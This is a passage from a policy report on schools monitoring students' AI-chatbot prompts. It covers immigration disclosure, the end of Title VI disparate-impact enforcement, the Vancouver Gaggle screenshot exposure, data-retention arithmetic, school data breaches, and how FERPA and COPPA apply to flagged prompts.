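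In Laird and colleagues' 2025 survey, about 6% or 7% of students and teachers at monitored schools said immigration agents had contacted a student because of something the monitoring picked up, roughly the same as a year earlier. Like CDT's other figures of this kind, these count people who had heard of a case, so the share of students whom agents contacted must be far smaller.

About 14% of students who said their school monitored personal devices reported such contact, compared with 6% of those whose school monitored school-issued devices. The personal-device group was also more likely to report police contact and trouble over a student's reaction, but not trouble for something done online.

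The comparison is rough. Only 276 students were in the personal-device group, and at least 162 must have been in both groups, since the survey included 888 students at monitored schools. Schools that monitor personal devices may also be stricter in other ways. Students who have heard that agents came for a classmate may be more likely to believe that their school monitors everyone's phone, which would produce the same pattern without any difference in monitoring.

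Schools also share information with immigration authorities in other ways. In the same survey, 17% of teachers said their school or district had shared student information such as grades, attendance or discipline records with immigration enforcement, and 9% said they knew of a staff member at their school who had reported a student to immigration officials without being asked. Under *Plyler v. Doe*, a 1982 Supreme Court decision, undocumented children have the same right to a free public education as other children, and schools shouldn't discourage them from enrolling. Yet 23% of teachers said their school's official records showed whether a student was undocumented.

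A prompt log could record a family's immigration status even if the school never asks about it. If one of Dana's classmates asks ChatGPT on a school laptop what to do if agents come for her mother, that question may reveal her family's status. Safety alerts would not require storing the question, but a full named log would keep it.

### Disparate impact and the federal retreat

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly all public schools. *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations* (2026), from the New Jersey School Boards Association, explains that a school could be liable for a neutral policy that burdened one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. This is known as disparate impact liability.

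For decades, federal agencies included this idea in their Title VI rules. The Justice Department's rule covered methods that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination" (Federal Register, 2025). Under such a rule, the 20 and 40 false alarms in the two invented groups could have led to an investigation if the groups differed by race. The district would have had to justify the software, and investigators could have asked whether another product would do the job with less unequal results.

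Families can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI because the Supreme Court ruled out such suits by individuals in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), as National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability* notes. Enforcement therefore depended on federal agencies, which have stopped enforcing the rule.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability in all contexts. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI rules that December. The Education Department followed with a final rule, *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), which took effect on July 24, 2026. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) write in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated* that the department's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination. They expected a legal challenge,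 partly because the rule took effect without public comment, which is unusual for so large a change.

The U.S. Department of Education argues that the old standard let demographic data alone prove a violation and pushed schools to weigh race when they disciplined students. According to Education Week, it also argues that the standard conflicts with the wording of Title VI and raises constitutional problems. The concern about numbers is partly justified here, because a district afraid of an investigation could raise the threshold for flagging Group B until its false alarms fell to 20 and miss some of the eight students in real danger.

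Sixty civil rights and education groups replied that discrimination isn't always explicit and that courts have recognized this for decades, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said districts may keep harmful policies if they know the department won't investigate. This is particularly relevant to monitoring software, because a district that buys a classifier whose maker doesn't know any student's race will almost never intend to discriminate. A standard that requires intent will therefore rarely cover such a district. The better remedy for Group B would be a classifier that reads the group's dialect correctly, because it would cut false alarms without missing students, but the department no longer has a rule that would push districts to ask for one.

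In 2024, before these changes, the Education Department issued guidance on how schools' use of AI could amount to discrimination. Whether or not that guidance is still formally in effect, the department no longer enforces any part of it that relied on unintended effects by race. In the fall of 2026, the department and the Justice Department withdrew seven more civil rights documents. These dealt with English learners, racial discrimination and harassment, and college admissions, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

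Some protection remains because the July rule changed only the Title VI regulations, not the separate federal laws on disability and sex discrimination, which the 2022 letter also invoked. State civil rights laws still apply, as Mitropoulos and Hildonen point out, and a few may cover unintended discriminatory effects. Before signing a contract, a district can also ask a vendor for its false alarm rates on harmless prompts in different dialects and languages, which the vendor can produce without knowing any student's race.

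## The exposed student files in Vancouver, Washington

A mistaken or biased alert hurts a student because someone at school reads it. Alerts can also reach outsiders by accident or theft, and the damage then depends partly on how many the school and its vendor have kept. The clearest case comes from Vancouver, Washington, where the school district uses Gaggle to monitor about 22,000 students.

### Links that needed no password

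Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press sent the district a public records request about the kinds of content Gaggle flagged. Gaggle saves a screenshot of whatever sets off an alert, and district officials gave the reporters links to the screenshots without realizing that the links needed no password. Bryan and Lurye report that the links opened almost 3,500 files with students' names showing, and anyone else with the links could have read them.

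Students had written about depression, heartbreak, suicide, addiction, bullying and eating disorders. The files also held poems, college essays and parts of role-play sessions with AI chatbots. One student had answered an online survey by describing racist bullying and slurs against trans people. The survey's unidentified author had falsely promised confidentiality.

Gaggle had flagged more than 1,000 documents in Vancouver for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Some were false alarms, such as an essay about the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends. A principal called in one sophomore over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

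The district apologized for releasing the files. Bryan and Lurye mention no letter or call to the families of the students in them, and some parents probably first heard about the release from the press. One parent praised the district's efforts to keep children safe but asked what she could do about the release, "Pull my kid out of school?" Bryan explained in Marketplace's *Schools are using AI tracking software on student devices, recent investigation shows* (2025) that Vancouver lets families opt out of the monitoring, but opting out wouldn't undo the exposure of screenshots that people had already opened.

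After the reporters' discovery, Gaggle began requiring a Gaggle login to open screenshots more than 72 hours old. The company said it had already been working on the change but hadn't yet given it to every customer. Links to newer screenshots still work without a login, because staff often get alerts on their phones late at night and may have only minutes to respond.

A principal who can't remember a password at 2 a.m. could lose time that matters. But staff could stay logged in on their phones, or the alert could tell them whom to call and keep the screenshot behind a login.

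The change still helps a great deal. If the 3,500 files had built up over a year, Gaggle was adding about ten a day, and the new rule would leave about 30 open at any time. Those 30 would be the newest, though, and might involve students in crisis that week. The rule also limits only who can open a screenshot, not how long Gaggle keeps it.

The Vancouver counselor who gets three or four alerts a month called Gaggle "good for catching suicide and self-harm." The counselor, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said of families who hadn't known their child was struggling, "We open that door for that help." Bryan told Marketplace that the district and Gaggle listened to the criticism but felt that privacy concerns didn't outweigh this kind of help.

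The district could have kept the safety benefit of the alerts without exposing the files. A counselor helps by calling a family soon after an alert arrives, and leaving the screenshot accessible to strangers the following spring adds very little to that help.

### Why flagged records are so sensitive

A student may write thousands of emails, searches and essays on school accounts in a year, and most of them would not interest a stranger. Gaggle's software and reviewers pick out the few that suggest something is wrong and label each with a name and a category. This sorting saves the counselor time, but it would also make it easier for a blackmailer to find sensitive material.

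If a school's software flags Dana's sentence about not seeing the point of anything lately, that sentence may be all that a reader of the alert file learns about her. A full log of her prompts would also show her hundreds of questions about *Hamlet* and chemistry.

Sorting matters less than it used to, because a thief can now have a language model search a stolen archive for the most painful passages. A full named log would contain everything in the alert file, plus whatever the classifier missed. The full log is therefore worse if someone copies all of it, though the alert file is probably worse if someone opens a few entries by accident, as could have happened in Vancouver.

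Students can't do much after either kind of exposure. They can change a stolen password, but they can't make what they wrote about an eating disorder at 14 private again. False alarms can also harm students, because a stranger who finds a violent short story labeled as a threat has no way to know that the principal dismissed the alert.

### How the retention period sets the size of a breach

If flagged prompts arrive at a steady rate and the vendor deletes each one after a fixed period, the number stored is the daily rate times the number of days each is kept. Securly counted 24,174 flagged prompts across its customers in 80 days, or about 302 a day. The same customers' students held about 14,950 chatbot conversations a day.

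| Retention period | Flagged prompts in store | All conversations in store |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,100 | 449,000 |
| 90 days | 27,200 | 1.3 million |
| Six months | 55,000 | 2.7 million |
| Seven years | 772,000 | 38 million |

GoGuardian keeps its prompt log for at most six months. A vendor that sets no fixed limit could keep a student's prompts for seven years, from the start of sixth grade to graduation.

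Only a breach at the vendor could expose these totals. Averaged over the 1,312 districts in Securly's data, storing flagged prompts for seven years would leave about 590 per district, and storing them for 30 days would leave about seven. Districts that use Securly's alerts would have more, because some of the 1,312 probably don't use them. The rate will also change. The 80 days included the winter holidays, which probably lowered the average. Summers would lower it further, while growing use of chatbots would raise it.

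A thief who copies the store once gets whatever it holds that day. A thief who keeps copying new entries for 90 days without being noticed would get about 36,300 flagged prompts from a system with a 30-day limit, four times the number in the table. The same thief would get about 799,000 from a seven-year store. Short retention therefore cuts the loss to less than a twentieth, but it is less effective than against a single copy, and it doesn't delete screenshots that staff have forwarded or files they have exported.

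### Thefts and accidents

The largest recent theft of school data hit PowerSchool, whose software stores student records for schools in the United States and Canada. In 2024 a Massachusetts college student got into its network with stolen login credentials and copied data to a server in Ukraine. The company then received a threat to leak the data of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, including Social Security numbers and medical information, unless it paid about $2.85 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts' *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). Prosecutors didn't name the company, but PowerSchool confirmed that the man they convicted was behind its breach, according to Global News (2025).

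Schools can't count on a ransom payment to get stolen records deleted. PowerSchool paid one to have its data erased, but the attackers kept the data and began extorting school districts, SecurityWeek reports.

The best evidence that keeping data longer makes a breach worse comes from Ontario. The PowerSchool breach affected about 5.2 million Canadians, 3.86 million of them in Ontario, according to Global News' *PowerSchool breach shows need for bringing school boards in line with provincial reporting*. The Peel district's records went back to 1965 and Toronto's to 1985. Schools and the province had also kept health-card and social insurance numbers. Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, said that the amount of information the institutions had kept made the breach worse, and that school boards had collected sensitive details they didn't need for education.

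Long retention was only part of the problem. The Ontario and Alberta commissioners found that some or all of the schools' governing bodies had weak contracts with PowerSchool, didn't check its security properly, and gave its support staff remote access for longer than a repair required (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach*, 2025). A district that sends prompts to a monitoring company depends on the same kinds of contracts and checks.

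In October 2026 California warned families about a months-long breach at Educational Testing Service, which runs the state's school exams. *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* (Greig, 2026) reports that the stolen data covered every student enrolled in the state's public schools since 2023, as well as students who had left since 2006 without confirming a transfer to another school. The records included disability type, country of origin and eligibility for a program that serves homeless students. As in Ontario, the breach affected people who had left school long before, because their records had been kept.

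Families may wait a long time to learn of a breach. Grandview School District (2026), also in Washington, discovered unauthorized activity on its computers in October 2024. It notified about 9,000 people 21 months later, according to Comparitech's *Grandview School District warns 9,000 people of data breach 21 months later* (2026). Comparitech counted 83 confirmed ransomware attacks on American educational institutions in 2024, 56 in 2025 and 12 so far in 2026. Attacks may have become rarer, but with delays like Grandview's, some recent ones may not be public yet.

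Schools also release records by mistake, without any intruder. Fairfax County, Virginia, gave a parent advocate tens of thousands of confidential records that identified special education students and included mental health data, according to The 74's *Virginia's Fairfax Schools Expose Thousands of Sensitive Student Records*. As in Vancouver, the person who received the files revealed the problem, but someone with worse intentions could have kept quiet.

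Prosecutors, regulators and California officials describe cases that show school data gets out often and in large amounts, but the stolen data they describe doesn't include chatbot prompts or safety alerts. Among the cases here, only Vancouver's shows what a file of alerts contains.

In CDT's 2025 survey, Laird and colleagues found that 23% of teachers said their school had experienced a large-scale data breach during the 2024–25 school year. The share of schools may differ, because CDT surveyed teachers, and large schools employ more of them than small ones. The figure was 18% among teachers who used AI for few or no school purposes, 23% among those who used it for some, and 28% among those who used it for many. Each group had more than 220 teachers, so the ten-point gap between the lowest and highest figures is probably not due to chance alone.

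The gap doesn't show that AI caused the breaches, because CDT asked teachers about both at the same time and didn't ask how the intruders got in. Schools where teachers use a lot of AI probably use a lot of other software too, and each product may hold its own copy of student data. Teachers who like technology may also pay more attention to breach notices. PowerSchool began notifying districts of its breach in January 2025 (K-12 Dive, 2025), in the middle of the school year CDT asked about. That breach began with a stolen login and could have affected a school that used no AI.

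### Reasons to keep flagged records

One drawback of deleting everything after 30 days is that staff could no longer see a pattern in repeated alerts. The Vancouver district has an example of repeated warnings, though it concerns a teacher. District records show that officials admonished him about his boundaries with students in 2009, 2013, 2014 and 2017, according to OPB's *Vancouver Public Schools releases findings into teacher sexual misconduct allegations* (2025). If the district had kept those records only briefly, each warning could have looked like the first.

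But in the teacher's case an official had judged each incident before recording it, and the records concerned an adult with power over children. Many alerts about students turn out to be nothing. If staff have confirmed a concern about a student, they have a good reason to keep a record of it for as long as the student is at the school. For unconfirmed alerts, a count of earlier flags would show most of the pattern without storing the student's words. The Vancouver records also show the limits of keeping a file, since the district had all four warnings when students protested in January 2025 over its handling of the allegations.

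Lawsuits are another reason to keep records. A district that expects one generally has to stop deleting relevant records, a requirement called a legal hold. A hold covers the records of the people in the dispute, so it doesn't justify keeping everyone else's. But a family may not complain until after the records are deleted. The Marana student, for example, sued the year after his suspension. Schools could reduce this problem by keeping an alert longer when it leads to discipline, a police visit or an involuntary examination, because those cases are the most likely to end up in court.

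Holding records for a lawsuit creates more copies of them, some in lawyers' offices. In 2014, a law firm defending Seattle Public Schools against a complaint accidentally sent records on about 8,000 students, most of them in special education, to a person involved in the case (Dissent, 2014, *Seattle Public Schools fires law firm after their failure to redact*).

Parents may also want to see what the software flagged. If a counselor questions a student in January and the parents hear about it in May, a 90-day limit will already have erased the screenshot they need to judge whether the school overreacted. Telling students promptly about a flag would solve much of this problem, because they or their families could ask for the record before it is deleted.

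A student's flagged prompt is of little use to other students, but some school records have lasting value to other families. Lawyers can use an old special education ruling to argue a new child's case, for example. Open-government advocates in Washington State objected when officials destroyed old rulings, and one lawyer had relied heavily on a 2017 decision that is no longer on the state's website, according to The Spokesman-Review.

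Schools also need to be able to show that they acted. Gaggle's chief executive told Bryan and Lurye that when a student's online exploration turns into something like a threat, "the school's going to be held liable." To prove that it responded, a district mostly needs a record of what the adults did, such as a note that a counselor met the student the next morning and called home, though the risk of liability might lead it to keep every alert.

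In a Washington special education complaint, a district's own correspondence helped establish what had happened, including what the district had done wrong. OSPI (2024), the state's education office, reports that the district responded with copies of its letters to and from the parents and its records policy. The district also admitted that a case manager had broken the policy and released a student's identifying information to classmates and their families. Such records would be less useful in a dispute over whether a counselor took a suicide alert seriously enough, because someone would have to read what the student wrote.

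Records can also be evidence against a school. During the 2023–24 school year, the Owasso, Oklahoma, school district received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts, including 168 for harassment. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. The findings concerned those reports, but stored alerts could help investigators in a case like this establish what staff knew and when. A district worried mainly about liability would therefore have a reason to delete them. Deleting alerts on a schedule set in advance, and pausing it when a complaint arrives, would make it harder for a district to erase only the embarrassing ones.

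## FERPA and COPPA rules on flagged prompts

No federal law sets a number of days after which a school must delete a flagged prompt, but two laws affect who can see it. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, applies to schools that receive federal education money. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, applies to companies that collect personal information online from children under 13, and limits how long they can keep it.

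Suppose two siblings, Dana, 16, and Theo, 12, each type "i dont see the point of anything lately" into a chatbot on a school laptop. The same monitoring software flags both prompts and logs them under the students' names. FERPA treats the two entries the same way, but COPPA covers only Theo's because he is under 13. COPPA's rules apply to the companies that hold his entry, not to his school.

### When a log entry becomes an education record

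The U.S. Department of Education's FERPA regulations, *34 CFR Part 99*, define an education record as anything recorded that directly relates to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. Dana's flagged prompt therefore counts even if the only copy is on a vendor's server. Her question about Hamlet's mother probably counts too, if the log stores it under her name. In Chalkbeat's *Schools must share child gender identity info with parents* (2025), LeRoy Rooker, who oversaw FERPA at the Education Department for 21 years, says education records include school counseling records and written records about a student's gender identity.

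A district would have trouble arguing that a homework question about Hamlet doesn't relate to the student who asked it when the product files every entry by student and lets administrators search by name. It has more room to argue that it doesn't "maintain" the prompt. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that students could grade each other's papers without breaking FERPA, and suggested that maintaining a record means something like keeping it in a records room or a permanent database. Software that scans a prompt, finds nothing and discards the text within seconds probably doesn't maintain a record, but a log that holds the text for six months almost certainly does.

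Replacing Dana's name with a code doesn't take the entry outside FERPA while the school has the key. The regulations count a student number as identifying information, along with anything else that would let a reasonable person at the school work out who the student is. A school can treat a record as anonymous only after it removes all of that information and reasonably concludes that nobody could identify the student from the rest. Prompts that mention Dana's teacher, team and brother might well fail that test. The code stops an assistant principal from browsing, but if Dana's father asked for her records, the school could match the code to her name and would probably have to show him her entries. To prevent this, the school would have to destroy the key early or keep only totals.

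FERPA makes an exception for personal notes. If Dana's counselor writes down that Dana is afraid of her father, uses the note only as a memory aid, and shows it to nobody except a temporary substitute, it isn't an education record. It probably becomes one once the counselor copies it into the monitoring company's dashboard, where the principal can read it.

### How a vendor becomes a school official

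A school ordinarily needs a parent's signed consent before it gives identifiable information from a student's record to anyone outside the school. Schools send prompts to monitoring companies without this consent because the FERPA regulations let a contractor count as a "school official". The contractor must do work the school would otherwise give its own employees, and the school must directly control how the contractor uses and keeps the records. The contractor can use the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them, and generally can't pass them on without consent.

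Monitoring easily meets the condition about employees, since a school could have its own staff read flagged prompts. Direct control is more doubtful. The contractors who read students' messages remotely for Gaggle may have followed the terms of its contracts, but it's hard to see how any district controlled their work. The regulations don't explain what direct control requires, so in practice the contract has to define it.

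School officials may read records in which they have a "legitimate educational interest". Each school defines that phrase itself and publishes the definition in a yearly notice to parents. The school must also use reasonable methods to keep officials out of other records, either through the software or through an effective policy. Administrators can apparently open GoGuardian's prompt log without giving a reason, so a district using it may have to rely mostly on policy.

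FERPA also requires a school to keep a list of the people who asked for or received a student's records, but the list need not include school officials. Dana's parents could usually learn from it that a police officer outside the school had received her prompt, but FERPA would give them no right to learn which administrators or vendor reviewers had read it.

### What Dana's parents can ask for

Parents of a student under 18 can inspect the student's education records. The school must comply within 45 days and answer reasonable requests to explain what the records mean. It may charge for copies but not for searching, so a parent requesting their own child's prompts would not face a search fee, unlike the student journalists in Lawrence, who used a public records law.

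Both parents have this right, even if one has moved out, unless a court order, state law or binding document on a matter such as custody specifically revokes it. FERPA has no exception for a student who is afraid of a parent. If Dana's prompt also describes a friend's problems, her father can see only the information about Dana.

Federal officials have enforced this right most visibly in disputes over gender identity. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Education found that California's education department was violating FERPA through policies that pressured school staff to withhold information about students' gender identity from parents. California sued the next month. In its complaint, the State of California (2026) argues that FERPA creates no affirmative duty to disclose records to parents and that federal officials singled out transgender students.

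The two sides may be closer than the lawsuit suggests on what schools must do when a parent asks for records. The California Department of Education's *Further Update Regarding FERPA* (2026), a letter to superintendents about gender support plans kept outside a student's main file, starts from the rule that parents of students under 18 can inspect education records on request. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, likewise concluded that FERPA "requires that educational agencies and institutions furnish such records to parents upon request", according to Lumpkin (2026) in *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents*. The office's opinion doesn't bind courts, but it shows the position federal lawyers will take there.

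Dana's father could therefore probably read her question about how to come out if it were still in the log. Moving the entry to a folder that only counselors can open wouldn't prevent this. *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information* (Gibbs, 2026) reports the Education Department's argument that parents keep their rights to gender-related records stored in a separate file. The school has more freedom before it creates the record, since FERPA doesn't require it to log prompts.

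When Dana turns 18, the right to inspect her records passes to her, and she can read any prompts she typed at 16 that the school has kept. The school can still show the records to a parent who can claim her as a tax dependent, so turning 18 halfway through senior year may protect her privacy less than she expects.

FERPA also gives families a way to challenge a false alarm. A parent who thinks a record is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of the student's privacy can ask the school to amend it. If the school refuses, the parent can have a hearing, though a school employee with no direct interest in the outcome may run it. A parent who loses can add a statement, which the school must keep with the record and disclose with it. This process might have helped the Vancouver sophomore whose short story set off an alert, but only if the family knew the record existed.

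FERPA lets a school delete a record at any time unless a request to inspect it is outstanding. Suppose Dana's school deletes flagged prompts after 30 days. If her father asks to see hers on day 31, the school has nothing to show him and has broken no federal rule. If he asks on day 25, the school must keep the entry until he has seen it, which could take until day 70. Vendors that delete entries automatically therefore have to let schools pause deletion, or Dana's school would violate FERPA five days after her father's request.

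### Police, courts and immigration agents

Suppose the alert about Dana arrives on a Sunday night and nobody answers at home. If the school finds an "articulable and significant threat", FERPA lets it share information from her record, without consent, with anyone who needs it to protect her or someone else. The school can consider everything it knows about the situation, and the Education Department won't overrule its decision if it had a rational basis at the time. The school must record the threat and who received the information. It can call the parents of a student under 18 even without an emergency, since they can see the record anyway.

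Schools have good reasons to want this much discretion. An officer who has to wait for a lawyer's opinion before learning Dana's address can't help her in time, and the deputies who stopped the Deltona student before he boarded the bus needed his name within minutes. The deference also protects a principal who makes an honest mistake late at night.

However, the exception is a poor fit for a standing arrangement that sends every alert to the police. The regulations call for a decision about a particular threat, which implies that somebody acting for the school has looked at the prompt and can state the danger. A classifier's label is weak support for that decision, particularly in a district where most alerts are false alarms. A vendor's reviewer might be able to make the decision on the school's behalf, but the regulations don't settle the question.

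Advocates disagree about who should hear first about a flagged prompt. Venzke, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, told the House education committee that privacy lets people seek help and advice "without fear of retribution, judgment, or abuse". Sharp (2025), in *Safeguarding Student Privacy and Parental Rights*, testified for Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, that "Parents know and love their children best." Neither view gives much support to calling an officer before a counselor or parent when a student has typed something sad but made no threat. The two views would conflict if Dana had typed that she was afraid of her father.

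FERPA's definition of education records excludes records that a school's "law enforcement unit" creates and keeps for a law enforcement purpose. The unit can be a team of officers or an office that the school has put in charge of physical security. If the school forwards Dana's alert to this unit, the alert is still an education record, with the usual limits. But a report that an officer then writes about Dana is the unit's own record, so FERPA doesn't give her parents a right to see it or stop the unit from sharing it.

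A district could have its security office run the monitoring and keep the alerts, then might argue that they are law enforcement unit records, which FERPA does not count as education records. In Minneapolis, the security chief bought Gaggle and took some of the alerts himself. A parent could reply that the vendor created the alerts while working for the district as a whole, and that staff used them for counseling and discipline. The parent probably has the better argument, but the regulations predate this software.

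A school may also release the record without consent to comply with a court order or lawful subpoena, but it must usually make a reasonable effort to notify the parents first so that they can object. It doesn't have to notify them if a court has ordered secrecy, as can happen with grand jury subpoenas. Someone who receives a record in an emergency generally can't pass it on without the parents' consent, but that limit doesn't apply to records released under a subpoena.

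FERPA has no exception for immigration enforcement. It lets the US attorney general's representatives see records to audit education programs or enforce the federal rules attached to them, but not to enforce immigration law. To get a prompt like the one Dana's classmate wrote about her mother, agents would generally need a parent's consent, a court order or a subpoena. Immigration agencies can issue some subpoenas without a judge, and the FERPA regulations require only that a subpoena be lawful. FERPA permits a district to comply with a subpoena but doesn't require it to, so the district can make the agency go to court to enforce it.

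Agents can get other information more easily. Many schools designate some facts as "directory information", which they can release without consent unless parents have opted out. This can include a student's address, phone number, and date and place of birth. FERPA also doesn't bar agents from getting the school police unit's own reports, so a prompt that leads to an officer's report could reach them through that report.

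Teachers told CDT that some school staff report students to immigration officials without being asked. FERPA restricts what staff disclose from education records, so it would apply to a teacher who repeated something from the prompt log but not to one who overheard the same thing in a hallway. But the office that would investigate the school is part of the same federal government that received the tip.

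| Who wants Dana's named prompt | What FERPA allows without her parents' consent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Either parent | The school must show it | Only information about Dana, and only until she turns 18 unless she is a tax dependent |
| Police in an emergency | The school may share it | The school must identify a significant threat and write it down |
| Anyone with a court order or lawful subpoena | The school may hand it over | The school must usually try to warn her parents first |
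| Immigration agents | No special access | They need a court order, a subpoena or another exception |
| A school she transfers to | The school may send it | Her parents can ask for a copy and a hearing |

Every row depends on the school having an entry that somebody can match to Dana. If the school kept only the number of chatbot conversations per week, none of these people could get her words from it. If it kept flagged entries for 30 days, they could get one sentence during that time. A full named log would give them everything she had typed, including parts unrelated to their reason for asking. They could still ask the chatbot company for its copy if they knew which company it was.

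### What COPPA adds for a 12-year-old

COPPA applies to online services directed to children and to other companies that know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. A monitoring vendor whose class list puts Theo in sixth grade would have trouble claiming it didn't know he was under 13. The chatbot company may also be covered, so both companies could have duties to Theo's family over the same prompt. COPPA places no duties on the school.

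A company covered by COPPA must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects a child's information. It must also let them review the information, have it deleted and stop further collection. FERPA gives parents no right to have an accurate record deleted.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the COPPA regulations for the first time since 2013 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Under the retention rule in eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, a company may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose it was collected for, and the information "may not be retained indefinitely". The company must publish a written retention policy in its online notice. The policy must give the purposes for collecting the information, the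 business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it.

K-12 Dive points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) didn't specify a maximum retention period, so how long a vendor can keep a prompt depends heavily on its stated purpose. If a vendor collects Theo's prompt to alert a counselor, it has little reason to keep the text once the counselor has dealt with the alert. If the stated purpose is to give districts a searchable history of AI use, the vendor could arguably keep the same text for months. A vendor can lengthen the period by describing the product more broadly, although parents and districts can now read the description and object.

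GoGuardian limits its prompt log to six months, which is a definite timeframe. Securly and Lightspeed publish no fixed limit for current customers, which looks uncomfortably close to indefinite retention. The companies could answer that the school decides how long to keep the data, or that their written policies for younger children set shorter periods.

The rule also applies only to the vendor. If an administrator has exported Theo's conversations to a spreadsheet, the school can keep the spreadsheet for years even if the vendor deletes its copy on time, because only FERPA governs the school. When Theo turns 13, his new prompts fall outside COPPA. The log could then hold two entries made a day apart, with a legal limit on how long the vendor can keep only the earlier one.

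### Whether a school can consent for parents

Monitoring companies usually rely on FTC guidance that a school can consent in the parents' place, rather than writing to each student's parents for permission. *Simplifying Classroom Consent*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes the guidance as allowing schools to "act as the parent's agent" for online programs that serve only the students and the school system. The guidance's examples include homework help lines, research tools and web-based tests. When a school gives permission, the company can presume that the school has the parents' consent.

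This guidance has a weak legal basis. The Federal Trade Commission's *Complying with COPPA* (2015), an earlier version of its answers to common questions, warns that the answers are staff views and don't bind the commission. Sonja Trainor, who directed the National School Boards Association's council of school attorneys, told Education Week that the FTC had let schools consent "not based on law or regulation, but as a practical reality". She said the arrangement carried risk for schools.

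In 2024 the FTC proposed adding school consent to the COPPA rule. It dropped the idea from the 2025 version because the Education Department had announced plans to revise the FERPA regulations, and the FTC wanted to avoid a conflict between the two sets of rules. It said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance. The FERPA revisions had still not arrived by July 2026, when Nixon Peabody's *Higher Ed Rules to Watch* (2026) listed FERPA among the changes on the Education Department's agenda. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Won't Bring Privacy Cases Over Age Verification Tech* (2026) reported that in February the FTC was considering further COPPA updates. Each agency has a reason to wait for the other, and for now schools have only the staff guidance.

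School groups wanted the abandoned proposal to pass. The Public Interest Privacy Center (PIPC) said it was "incredibly disappointed" and cited a warning from AASA, the superintendents' association, about a push to ban school consent and require parents to opt in or out. A teacher can't easily run a lesson if a few families haven't returned a form. The proposal would also have imposed strict contract terms on vendors, so its abandonment was a loss for people who worry about student data too.

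Supporters of parental consent can reply that the guidance was written for homework tools. Many parents who would let a school choose a math program might want a say before software reads everything their 12-year-old types at night. Vancouver already lets families opt out of monitoring, so offering a choice is at least workable.

Schools' strongest argument for consenting to monitoring in place of parents is safety. If every parent must agree, an abusive parent can refuse, and the child who most needs an adult to notice goes unwatched. That argument justifies live alerts about danger, but not letting a school consent, on behalf of parents who would object, to a log of a child's ordinary questions.

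The present arrangement benefits vendors because it spares them from contacting families they have never dealt with. The FTC showed the limits of that arrangement in 2023, when it brought a case against Edmodo, an online classroom platform that it accused of using children's data for advertising. Edmodo had told schools and teachers that they were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces COPPA Settlement Against Ed Tech Provider*. The FTC charged that Edmodo had handed its own duties to schools while giving them confusing and inaccurate information about consent. The agency had never before called a company's dealings with schools an unfair trade practice.

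The settlement barred Edmodo from using schools as go-betweens to collect parents' consent and limited when it could rely on a school's own permission. Edmodo also had to set a deletion deadline of no more than a year and delete models or algorithms built with information collected from children without proper consent, according to the Federal Trade Commission's advice to other companies. The agency suspended the order's $6 million penalty because Edmodo couldn't pay.

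Edmodo is a limited precedent because the company settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory, and the one-year cap applies only to Edmodo. A monitoring vendor that doesn't sell advertising is also in a better position than Edmodo was. But the requirement to delete models should worry companies that train classifiers on students' writing. If a vendor used younger children's prompts to improve a product it sells to other districts, it would be hard to argue that it collected them only for those children's school. An order to delete the resulting classifier would protect the children's privacy but could leave every customer with worse alerts.

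### How much force the laws have

Dana's parents can't sue her school under FERPA because the law gives individuals no right to sue, and the Education Department's Student Privacy Policy Office handles most enforcement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The parents could file a complaint with the office within 180 days of when they learned, or should have learned, of the violation. If the office agreed with them, it would tell the school what to change and give it time to comply voluntarily. Only after that could the department seek an order or withhold federal money.

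Withholding federal funding under FERPA is a drastic penalty for one misread transcript, and it would hurt the district's students more than the administrator who read it. A school can therefore be careless with a prompt log at little legal risk. If a vendor improperly shares student records, the school must cut off its access for at least five years. That penalty is easier to apply, though the vendor loses only one customer.

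Enforcement has recently become more aggressive, but in the other direction. *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* (Walsh, 2026) describes federal officials increasingly citing these laws in disputes with school districts. In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Education opened a FERPA investigation into a Kansas district over policies that kept students' transgender status from parents, and the department later brought in the Justice Department. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) sued the Kansas City, Kansas, schools over what it called secret gender transitions, and described the suit as the first of its kind. In November the Education Department opened investigations into five more districts, in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota. The superintendents' association titled its analysis of the Justice Department's opinion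 *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement*. The PPRA is a related law on surveys that ask students about sensitive subjects.

These cases accuse schools of showing parents too little, and none is about a school that let too many administrators, officers or contractors read a student's words. A district lawyer who follows them would probably worry more about refusing a parent's request than about a log that too many people can read. The easiest way to avoid both problems is to store less, but a district that fears being accused of hiding something may store more.

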